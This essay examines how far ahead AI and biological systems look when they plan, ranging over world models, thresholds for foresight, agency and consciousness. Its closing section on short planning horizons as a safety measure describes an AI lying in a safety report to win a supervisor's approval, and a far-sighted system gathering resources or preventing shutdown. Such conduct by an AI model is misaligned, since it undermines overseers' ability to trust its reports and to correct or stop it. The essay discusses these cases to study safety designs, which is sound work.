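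The term "world model" causes part of the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for many kinds of system, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates the world model, which describes what would follow from an action, from the planner, which uses those descriptions to choose an action.

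An agent can also have an excellent model and plan badly with it. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model wrote world models as computer programs. For a maze with four rooms, 40 of 49 programs were exactly right, yet the agents using the programs scored 0.049 out of a possible 0.639. The study attributes the low score to limited planning and to difficulty working out the current state from incomplete observations.

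A revaluation test can help distinguish stored answers from calculated ones. The tester repairs the lift, tells the robot that the lift now comes nine times in ten, and immediately asks the same questions again. A robot with stored answers will still switch at seven, while one that calculates from the probability will switch at nine. The second robot compares predicted consequences, but it may do so by arithmetic. Showing that a system simulates futures step by step requires other evidence, such as interventions on its internal plans.

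### Goal depth is not look-ahead

Goal depth counts the parts of a goal, not the steps needed to achieve it. "Eventually reach the charger" has a depth of one even if the charger is a thousand moves away. A goal of ten tries at the lift has a depth of 21, but after its first choice the robot only has to press the button, return to the lift and press again, which it can do without planning beyond the next press.

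The recovered model also predicts only one step at a time. An agent could chain these predictions to look many steps ahead, but the theorem doesn't show whether it does, or how many steps ahead it looks. Success at goals of depth 101 therefore doesn't imply a counterfactual depth of 101.

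## Deciding how much depth counts as foresight

Whether looking three steps ahead counts as foresight depends on what the word is used for, and the people who have proposed thresholds wanted it for different purposes. An evaluator who has established that a system looks three steps ahead therefore can't settle the question by running more tests on the system.

### One step

A system meets the lowest threshold for foresight if it compares what would follow from its possible actions, even if it looks no further than the next moment. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues call behaviour "sentient" if it depends on such predictions and "reactive" if it does not. They use "sentient" as a technical term and leave open whether the system feels anything.

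The best argument for a threshold of one step is that the first step makes more difference than any later one. A thermostat that simulates heating schedules can respond correctly to a new boiler on the first morning because it compares the results of its options. Looking further ahead only extends that ability. With a threshold of three or ten steps, whether a system had foresight would also depend on how its designer divided time into steps. The distinction between zero steps and one avoids this problem, because a timer doesn't compare options however time is divided.

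An experiment with cultured brain cells makes this threshold harder to accept. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues reported that neurons grown on electrodes had learned to play the video game Pong. Some electrodes stimulated the cells according to the positions of the ball and paddle, and others used the cells' activity to move the paddle. Whenever the paddle missed, the cells received unpredictable noise or the game restarted unpredictably. After a few minutes, the cells were producing short rallies.

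Friston and colleagues then simulated a player that looks one step ahead and avoids unpredictable signals. On a court five squares wide and six high, it managed rallies of up to seven hits. On a court eight wide and four high, where it had to start moving earlier, it never managed more than four. They suggest that the real cells may also have chosen actions by their predicted consequences. The simulation shows that one step of lookahead is enough for short rallies, but it doesn't show that the cells look ahead.

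If they do, a dish of neurons has foresight by the lowest threshold. The amount is tiny, since one step in the simulation represents about a quarter of a second. A defender of the threshold can consistently reply that a little foresight is still foresight, but an evaluator who reports only that a system "has foresight" in this sense will mislead most readers.

### A goal many moves away

Friston and colleagues also describe a more demanding kind of behaviour, which they call intentional. An intentional system works towards a particular end state, which may be many steps away. They think insects might show sentient but not intentional behaviour, and that mammals might show both.

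They compared the two on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves four coloured balls between three towers to reach a target arrangement. Two simulated players each evaluated only their next move. One preferred arrangements that resembled the target, and it failed every problem that required five or more moves. The other worked backwards from the target, marking every arrangement one move away, then every arrangement one move from those, until it reached the current arrangement. It then avoided any move that would take it off the marked path. It solved all 100 problems, including some that required eight moves or more.

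The designers of both players say they look one step ahead, but only one player has a counterfactual depth of one. The other works backwards, so its first move depends on the whole chain of moves leading to the target. If a tester blocked a move near the end of the chain, the player could work out a new chain and immediately change its first move. Its depth in an eight-move problem is therefore eight. An evaluator who relied on the phrase "one-step planning" in a system's documentation would miss this.

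Intentional behaviour is too narrow a threshold for foresight, though. It requires an exact goal and exact knowledge of which moves are possible, so Friston and colleagues accept that a baby cannot act intentionally in their sense. But many adults who look ahead have no exact goal either. Someone who saves for emergencies doesn't know whether the money will pay for a new roof or dental treatment, yet saving like this is an ordinary example of foresight.

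### A need not yet felt

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis set a higher standard. In *The evolution of foresight* (2007), they connect foresight with mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones. They doubt that other animals have this ability in its human form, and they give weight to whether an animal can act for a need it does not currently feel. Experiments test this by letting an animal eat its fill of one food and then having it choose what to store for later.

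One argument for this standard is that it excludes animals that respond only to what they need now. People's ability to prepare for needs they don't yet have also explains a good deal about human life, including winter clothes, insurance and schools.

A system can have foresight even when it acts on a present need. For example, a thirsty traveller in a desert knows of two wells. The nearer one is a day away but may be dry, and the other is three days away. Before setting off, she works out how much water she would have left in each case and whether she could get from the first well to the second. Her motive for planning is entirely a need she feels now, but she has looked three days ahead and compared several futures, so a definition of foresight should include her.

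The standard of acting for a future need also fits machines badly. A chess engine, a program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, has the same objective on every move. Its present and future needs never differ, so it can't pass the test however far ahead it searches. Acting for a future need is good evidence of foresight in animals because it rules out a simpler explanation, but that doesn't show that foresight requires it.

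### As far as the task demands

An engineer might say that a system looks far enough ahead when looking further would not change any of its choices. The required depth would then vary with the task. A robot balancing on one leg may need to predict only the next second, while a pension fund manager may need to consider the next forty years.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) developed a measure close to this in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, not to define foresight. Their effective horizon is roughly the number of steps a planner must search to find the best next action if it estimates what follows those steps by simulating random actions. The term "effective horizon" is also used for a number calculated from a discount factor, which describes how much weight a system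 gives to later rewards, not how difficult its task is.

In the maze with two routes, for example, there is a reward of 1 on the left and a prize of 3 in the third room on the right. A planner that searches one step to the right and then acts at random will always reach the prize, because there is nothing else to do on the way. It compares 3 with 1 and goes right. The effective horizon is therefore one step, although the prize is three steps away.

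Adding a side exit with no reward to each of the first two rooms makes the task harder without moving the prize. Random actions from the first room now reach the prize only one time in four, so a planner that searches one step values going right at 0.75 and goes left. A planner that searches two steps gets as far as the second room, where random actions reach the prize half the time, so it values the right-hand route at 1.5 and takes it.

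The full definition also includes the cost of estimating these averages:

$$H=\min_k\,(k+\log_A m_k)$$

Here k is the number of steps searched, A is the number of actions available at each step, and m is the number of random attempts the planner must make from the end of each searched sequence to find the best actions at least half the time. In the maze with exits, one attempt is enough when k is 2, so the effective horizon is 2. When k is 1, more attempts only make the planner more likely to choose wrongly. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 tasks from common benchmarks and found that it predicted the success of two standard learning methods better than earlier measures.

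A designer can't find the required depth by adding steps until the choice stops changing. In the original maze, a planner that ignores everything beyond its search makes the same choice whether it searches one step or two, but searching a third step reverses that choice. To be sure that further steps won't change the choice, the designer has to search them or know something about the task that rules out a change.

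The more serious difficulty with judging foresight by a task's demands is that some tasks demand almost none. If the nearest reward is always the best one, a myopic system makes every choice correctly and so meets the standard. That may be all a customer wants to know, but the same system would fail at a task that required passing up a near reward for a better one later. Whether a system meets the standard therefore depends on the task as well as the system.

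The table applies three of these thresholds to the same cases. It assumes that the bird compares the results of storing each food, which the experiments on jays have not established.

| System | Compares its own actions | Acts for a need not yet felt | Looks as far as its task demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step planner in a maze where the nearest reward is always best | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes | No | No |
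| Thirsty traveller choosing between wells | Yes | No | Yes |
| Well-fed bird storing food for a hungry morning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person who saves for ten years of retirement and lives for thirty | Yes | Yes | No |

The chess engine probably searches more steps ahead than anything else in the table, but it meets only one of the three thresholds. It doesn't search deeply enough for its task, because a deeper search would change some of its moves. The one-step planner does better only because its task is easy.

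### A matter of degree

It may make more sense to ask how much foresight a system has than to set a threshold. Limanowski and Friston treat depth this way in their work on consciousness, where they associate the degree of consciousness with how far into the future a system's possible plans extend. If one system looks nine steps ahead and another looks ten, it would be odd to say that only the second has foresight. Treating foresight as a matter of degree is also compatible with the one-step threshold, since a system that doesn't look even one step ahead would have zero foresight.

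But a scale needs a unit that applies to everything on it. A strong chess engine may search thirty plies ahead within a game, but it doesn't predict whether its computer will overheat, whether its opponent will go home or what will happen after the game. A dog may look only a little way ahead, but it may do so in many domains, including food, other dogs, the route home and the person holding the lead.

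Averaging depth across domains doesn't help, because the ranking depends on which domains we list, and there is no natural list. Suppose the engine looks thirty steps ahead in chess and none in nine other domains, while the dog looks two steps ahead in all ten. The engine's average is three and the dog's is two, so the engine ranks first. If we add ten more domains in which the dog looks two steps ahead and the engine looks none, the engine's average drops to 1.5 and the dog ranks first, though neither has changed.

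*The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), by the biologist Michael Levin, instead compares systems by their cognitive light cone, the region of space and time that contains the events a system can try to influence in pursuit of its goals. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains all the events that a signal from a given point could reach. A tick's cone is very small. A dog's covers its surroundings and the near future, while a person can work for something on the other side of the world or after their own death. Levin also describes cancer as a shrinking of the cone, in which cells that had served the goals of a whole body begin to serve only their own.

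The cone ranks the dog above the chess engine, whose goals concern 64 squares until the end of the game. For many purposes, this seems the better ranking. But a system's goals can extend far beyond what it can predict. A campaigner may work for world peace in two hundred years and have little idea what their own next speech will lead to. An evaluator would benefit from knowing both the size of a system's goals and the depth of its model, because a system with distant goals and a shallow model may cause a great deal of harm that it does not foresee.

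The cone also doesn't give a single number, because it has at least two dimensions, space and time. A village council might plan for one valley over fifty years, while a shipping company plans for the whole world over five. We can't say which has the larger cone without deciding how to weigh distance against time. A profile that lists depth for each domain is less convenient than a single score, but it avoids that arbitrary choice.

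### Does an agent need depth?

People often expect an agent to have some foresight. Friston builds this into his use of the word "agent", because systems with thick models act with a purpose and their beliefs affect their choices. Friston and colleagues' later division supports the same view, since only a system that considers the consequences of its actions can be said to select an action for a reason.

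*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. This definition doesn't require the system to look ahead. The paper represents a system and its surroundings as a network of causes, and describes how an experimenter could find the agents in it by changing how one variable affects another and observing which policies change.

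They illustrate it with a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its policy doesn't change, so it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, a trained reinforcement learning network that can no longer learn is generally not an agent by this definition, but the network together with its training process is.

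Agency in the causal sense and counterfactual depth can each exist without the other. In the maze with two routes, a learner with cached values is an agent in this sense as long as it keeps learning. If someone swaps the routes, it will make some bad choices, update its values and switch, but its counterfactual depth is zero throughout. Suppose instead that the simulating thermostat can't revise the heating rate in its model. If the owner installs a faster boiler, the thermostat will start the heating too early every morning from then on. It has depth because it compares futures, but by itself it isn't an agent in the causal sense.

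If the design process is included, a virus and its evolutionary history together count as an agent, because natural selection would have produced a different virus if the virus's actions had had different effects. This is awkward for anyone who shares Friston's intuitions, since he introduced depth partly to exclude viruses. Whether it is a fault depends on the question. A doctor has good reason to consider the whole lineage when asking whether a virus will adapt to a drug, but there is no such reason when the question is whether a single virus has chosen anything.

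The causal definition seems the better account of agency in general, because trial and error can adapt behaviour to its effects without any prediction. Friston's definition covers a narrower group, which we could call planners. The difference matters most when a mistake can't be undone. A planner may avoid a disaster that has never happened, while an agent that learns only from results has to experience a bad outcome, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it.

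### Does depth bring consciousness?

Friston's original proposal was about consciousness as well as planning, and some later authors have adopted it as a definition. *Conscious active inference I* uses a working definition of conscious agents as those that simulate possible futures to select a plan within a few hundred milliseconds. It then argues that ordinary neurons would be too slow to do this.

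A chess engine can easily meet the definition as stated. In a few hundred milliseconds, it can examine a very large number of continuations and select a move based on what it finds. Few people think it is conscious, and a faster processor doesn't make it more conscious, as it would if depth were sufficient for consciousness.

The usual reply is that the chess engine models the wrong kind of consequences. Friston writes of inference about *my* future, and he means consequences that affect the system's continued existence. The engine predicts what will happen to its king but not to itself, and it will still be running after it loses.

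Deane (2021) develops this reply in *Consciousness in active inference*. He argues that choosing plans by their expected free energy does not by itself produce experience. A conscious system must also estimate how much control it has over the outcomes that sustain it, and how reliable that control is, over timescales from its next movement to much longer stretches of its life. Deane calls this subjective valuation and connects it with feeling. On his account, a system's mood partly reflects how well it expects to cope.

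Deane wants his theory to answer what critics call the other systems argument, that a theory of consciousness should specify which systems besides awake people are conscious. His account excludes the chess engine, but the explanation now depends on self-maintenance and confidence in one's own control, with depth as one factor among several. Suppose an engineer uses a chess engine's search program to plan a robot's battery charging thirty steps ahead. The robot would then model its own survival in considerable depth. On Deane's account, this wouldn't be enough, even if the engineer doubled the search to sixty steps, because the robot doesn't evaluate its own control over many timescales.

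Some people who take psychedelic drugs report that their sense of self disappears completely. Deane considers this a serious challenge to theories that, like his, require a self-model. He replies that subjective valuation can continue after the usual self-model has broken down, so that experience remains but loses its familiar structure. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a report of losing the sense of self no longer counts against it.

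Evidence from human patients is mixed. People who lose consciousness respond only by reflex, which fits Friston's account. He also notes that researchers often study patients in minimally conscious states by asking them to imagine actions, such as playing tennis. A patient who can do this can simulate an action without performing it, so success is a good sign of awareness. Failure is less informative, because a patient might feel pain and hear voices but be unable to follow the instruction.

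Children born with hydranencephaly, a condition that leaves them without a working cortex, are a harder case for Friston. They are awake and seem to have emotions. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021) describes how the neuropsychologist Mark Solms uses this evidence to place the source of consciousness in older structures beneath the cortex. Solms identifies consciousness with felt uncertainty about the body's needs. If he is right, feeling doesn't depend on long plans, though it could still involve looking a very short way ahead. Nobody can be certain what these children experience, but their case doesn't support the idea that more depth means more consciousness.

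Everyday experience doesn't support that idea either. A person trying to catch a ball looks perhaps a second ahead, and a person filling in a pension form looks decades ahead, but the second person is not obviously more conscious. A defender could answer that consciousness depends on how far a person is able to look ahead, not how far they are looking at the moment. Whyte and colleagues similarly say that a belief is conscious if it *could* inform a choice between plans, whether or not it is doing so. But they don't think that the deepest beliefs are the most conscious. The slowest levels of the brain's model change too slowly to match what people experience, so Whyte and colleagues look for conscious content where rapidly changing signals become distinct alternatives, such as "a face" or "a house". They also think that the threshold at which a person can report a belief depends on the task.

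Other theories from the same tradition give depth a smaller role. Rorot reviewed nine, and mentions two as examples of theories that have begun to emphasise temporal depth. He finds that most of the nine share two concepts: precision, which is how reliable a system takes a signal or belief to be, and complexity, which is roughly how much it has to revise its beliefs to explain what it senses. He argues that these are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. He acknowledges that a review restricted to active inference gives more weight to temporal and counterfactual depth. The link between depth and consciousness is therefore one research programme's proposal, and researchers in closely related programmes dispute it. Measuring a machine's depth gives an evaluator very little reason to conclude that the machine is conscious.

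### Short horizons by design

Some AI safety researchers have considered limiting depth. A system that looks far ahead may predict that almost any goal is easier to achieve if it first gathers resources, wins people's trust or prevents them from switching it off. These steps have immediate drawbacks and later benefits, so a system that can't predict the benefits has less reason to take them.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that plans in a model of the world that stops after a fixed number of steps. The agent chooses as if nothing after that point mattered. It plans again after each action, so its horizon keeps moving forward.

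Suppose such an agent runs a machine that produces one unit an hour. The agent can run the machine normally, spend four hours building a better one that will produce 1.5 units an hour, or run the present machine too fast, which produces 1.2 units an hour but wrecks it permanently after ten hours. The table shows the total production the agent predicts for each option.

| Planning horizon | Run normally | Build a better machine | Run too fast | Choice |
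|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 | 9 | 12 | Run too fast |
| 20 hours | 20 | 24 | 12 | Build |
| 30 hours | 30 | 39 | 12 | Build |

The ten-hour limit works as intended on the second option. The agent doesn't invest in more power because it wouldn't recover what it put in within ten hours. But the same limit makes it destroy the machine, which the agents with longer horizons would never do. The damage begins just after the period the agent models, so the agent doesn't count it when comparing its options. A short horizon removes the agent's reasons to avoid distant harm as well as its reasons to pursue distant benefits.

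A limit on search may also fail to keep an agent's behaviour short-sighted. The player that solved the Tower of Hanoi evaluated one move at a time, but its backward search connected that move with a distant goal. Similarly, a system that has learned to estimate later value well can pursue distant rewards while searching only a step or two ahead. If training rewarded it for results that arrived months later, it may have learned habits that help bring them about without simulating them. A designer who wants a short-sighted system therefore has to limit what it learns from as well as how far it searches.

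Shimi and Hubinger (2021) propose a different kind of limit in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An LCDT agent chooses as if its decision could not affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. It can still predict what other agents will do, but it treats those predictions as fixed. The aim is to prevent deception, which works by changing what someone else decides.

When writing a safety report for a supervisor, an AI system that is an ordinary planner might predict that the supervisor will approve a false report 90 per cent of the time and an honest one 60 per cent of the time, and choose to lie. An LCDT agent uses the same probability of approval for both reports, perhaps 70 per cent, so it can't expect a lie to make approval more likely.

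LCDT is "myopic" in the unusual sense that the agent ignores every effect that passes through another agent's choice. LCDT doesn't limit how far into the future the agent looks. The agent could plant a tree and predict its height in fifty years, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on anyone's response to the planting. But it can't plan to ask a colleague for help, since it assumes that asking makes no difference. It also can't start a task on the basis that starting will lead it to finish. And someone has to tell it which parts of the world are agents. If the LCDT agent fails to recognise a committee or another program as an agent, it may still plan to manipulate them. A causal test like Kenton and colleagues' might help, but the agent would have to apply it correctly to things it had never met before.

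The supervisor does respond to the report. If an LCDT agent writes something alarming for reasons unrelated to the supervisor, the supervisor may still close a factory because of it. The agent left that result out of its calculation, just as the agent with the ten-hour horizon left out the broken machine. Neither limit restricts the effects an agent's actions can have. An agent with a planning horizon of one second can permanently delete the only copy of a database in one step.

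Limiting how long an action's effects last requires different measures, such as allowing only actions that people can reverse, or keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. A designer can also have a person or another system check each proposed action for later harm, but the checker has to look further ahead than the agent does. A checker whose horizon is also ten hours will approve running the machine too fast.
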